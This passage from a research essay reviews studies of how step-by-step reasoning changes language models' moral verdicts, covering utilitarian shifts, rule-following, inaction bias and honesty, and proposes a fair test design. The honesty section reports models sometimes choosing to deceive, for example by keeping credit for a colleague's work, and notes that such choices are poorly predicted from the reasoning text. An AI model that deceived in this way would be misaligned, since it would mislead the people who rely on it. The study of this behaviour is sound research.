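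These results count against a large utilitarian shift. They fit the predictions that reasoning has a small average effect and mostly confirms the initial answer. Reasoning may not have caused some of the changes, since up to seven of a model's 100 verdicts varied across the three answers within a single mode. But the test was weak, because Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two and Gemini's "instant" mode still allowed minimal reasoning. Many of the scenarios were also famous, so the models may have learned the usual answers in training.

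Madur also found that, on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 when the models reasoned first. But Madur had picked these scenarios because the models' immediate answers differed, so asking again without reasoning would probably also have increased agreement. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that a few of the 79 unanimous scenarios stopped being unanimous.

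### Rules, outcomes and inaction

Reasoning changed answers much more in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, where models had to act. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can protect several jobs, including their own, by falsifying a waiting time. Under the same length limit, the models either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation without judging it. This comparison matters because writing any text before an answer might change the answer.

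In situations where it had been inclined to break the norm, Meta's Llama model was 35 percentage points less likely to do so after reasoning than after restating. The reduction was 8 points for Ai2's OLMo-3, although the limit cut off most of its reasoning. Adding one sentence that named the norm to OLMo-3's restatement produced about a third of that reduction, so part of the effect came from naming the norm rather than from reasoning.

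In these scenarios, the option that followed the norm was almost always the less harmful one too. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote other scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let an absent third party suffer a loss. The model could follow the procedure, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the person in charge, which would respect the procedure but come too late. The table shows 258 choices by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

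| Choice without reasoning | Followed the rule after reasoning | Contacted the approver | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Contacted the approver | 27 | 55 | 9 |
| Broke the rule | 42 | 44 | 54 |

When reasoning changed a choice, it usually replaced an answer that would have protected someone with one that followed the procedure, which is almost the reverse of what the corrective model predicts. Of the 84 final choices to follow the rule, only 15 had been the same from the start, compared with 54 of the 65 final choices to break it. Reasoning changed more than half of all the choices, which counts against the prediction that it mostly confirms the first answer.

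The second conclusion is less certain. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it answers, and in a separate check its forced immediate answers matched its ordinary ones only 69% to 77% of the time, so some of the first answers may have been close to guesses. The scenarios also differ from sacrificial dilemmas because breaking the procedure harmed nobody and the story stated the rule. The results support the prediction about norms when the prompt states the norm, but the Footbridge dilemma states no rule against pushing people.

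Group discussion seems to affect moral verdicts differently from reasoning alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that discussion between models raised their sensitivity to consequences (C) without changing their sensitivity to moral norms (N) or preference for inaction (I). People also became more utilitarian in groups, but when they thought about reasons on their own, their N rose. Deliberation may likewise shift models' verdicts in different directions, depending on what the text is about.

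A change in reluctance to act could also look like a change in moral outlook. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of scenarios to measure this reluctance in eight models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. The friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks in the first version, and will kill it unless the driver objects in the second. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions has no consistent view about what should happen to the deer. The models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs.

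Telling models to reason first lowered that rate on average. Asking them to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again raised the rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has already chosen inaction then rationalises that choice. Reasoning also made some models recommend acting in both versions, so it did not simply remove the bias. In a standard sacrificial dilemma, where the utilitarian answer requires acting, a model that had only become less reluctant to act would seem more utilitarian.

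### Honesty and the effect of being asked to reason

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models with choices such as whether to correct a manager who praises them for a colleague's work, when honesty would cost them a raise. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, more often after reasoning, and generally more often still after reasoning for longer.

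Yuan and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. The human evidence is less clear, since the 2019 meta-analysis found that intuition made people lie more when the victim was abstract.

The content of the reasoning did not fully explain the change. Another model tried to predict each choice from the reasoning text alone. It was right about 97% of the time for honest choices but only 53% of the time for deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Asking a model to reason could also make it choose honesty before it had generated any reasoning. This resembles a demand effect, so a comparison between "reason first" and "answer now" may partly measure the effect of the instruction.

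Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable states of the model, so any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to end in honesty. They found that deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones on resampling. That by itself is weak evidence, because if a model is honest 80% of the time in a scenario, resampling will change a deceptive answer 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. They also found that deceptive answers lasted for fewer sentences during the reasoning, which is more informative. But disturbance alone can't explain Reblitz-Richardson's results, where restating the situation was less effective than reasoning about it.

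### Where reasoning improves answers

Reasoning greatly improves performance on some problems with a known answer. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a non-moral task in which a model had to decide when to stop. The model found the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning and in 74 without it.

But reasoning does not always reduce errors, even when there is a known standard for judging them. Kraishan tested whether reasoning protects models from six biases in everyday business decisions, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Any effect of that number is an error, whatever the right decision is. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases in any model. An instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced the effect of irrelevant numbers in all five test items, though with so few items this could be chance. Similarly, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman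 studied were no less affected by wording when they reflected. Reasoning seems to help when the first answer skipped a calculation, but much less when something irrelevant has already influenced how the model treats the problem.

Evidence on how reasoning affects models' moral verdicts is limited. Madur used ten sets of scenarios, and the scenarios within each set differed only in details such as a person's nationality or age. Reasoning reduced the number of sets with inconsistent verdicts from three to one in DeepSeek and from two to one in GPT-5.5 and Qwen. The other two models had one inconsistent set with or without reasoning. This is encouraging, but the total reduction is only four sets across five models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares quick replies with replies after four steps of reasoning, and reports that reasoning alone did not bring the replies into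 line with the models' own stated values.

None of these studies directly tests the prediction about misread facts. A researcher could test it by asking a model, in a separate conversation, how many people would die under each option. If the prediction is right, reasoning should improve verdicts mainly in the stories where the model gets the number wrong.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare the same model under three conditions: an immediate answer, an answer after reasoning, and an answer after a neutral restatement of the same length. Each answer should come from a separate conversation, because Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a tentative answer can influence the final one. The researchers should record the number of tokens the model used and count refusals separately from rejections.

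The test also needs many new stories. Asking one model 1,000 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like recruiting 1,000 people, and it reduces only the randomness in that model's answers. Suppose the effect of reasoning on approval varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of three points, about the size of Rehren's pooled human estimate, a researcher would need

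(2.8 × 15 / 3)² = 196 stories

however often the model answered each one.

Every story should have the four versions that the CNI model requires, so that researchers can estimate C, N and I separately. The two congruent versions, in which norms and consequences agree, would show whether reasoning reduces mistakes. As in Baron and Goodwin's study of people, researchers should also ask the language model which option the norms favour and which the consequences favour, because its answers may reflect a different interpretation of the story from theirs.

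Testing several wordings of each scenario is essential. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found in *Incoherent by Design?* that three fairly small models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons between differently framed questions about the same scenario. Answers can also change over time. Himmelreich gave the same version of GPT-4o the same prompt, and its approval in Switch still fell from 30% to 14% within nine days. The three conditions should therefore run side by side, in random order.

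A test with 200 stories, four versions of each, three wordings, three conditions and ten answers to each prompt would require 72,000 answers from each model. Madur's 3,000 answers cost about $30, so at that price the test would cost roughly $720 per model, or more with longer reasoning. To study the effect of training too, researchers could repeat the test on models that share their original weights but had different later training.

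Researchers can also follow a language model's verdict as it reasons, which is much harder with people. Yuan and colleagues stopped the reasoning after every sentence and made the language model choose. In Footbridge, the corrective model predicts that the language model will reject the action at first and approve it once it has compared the outcomes. If intuitions compete from the start, its choices should mostly stay the same, and change in either direction when it was almost evenly split at first.
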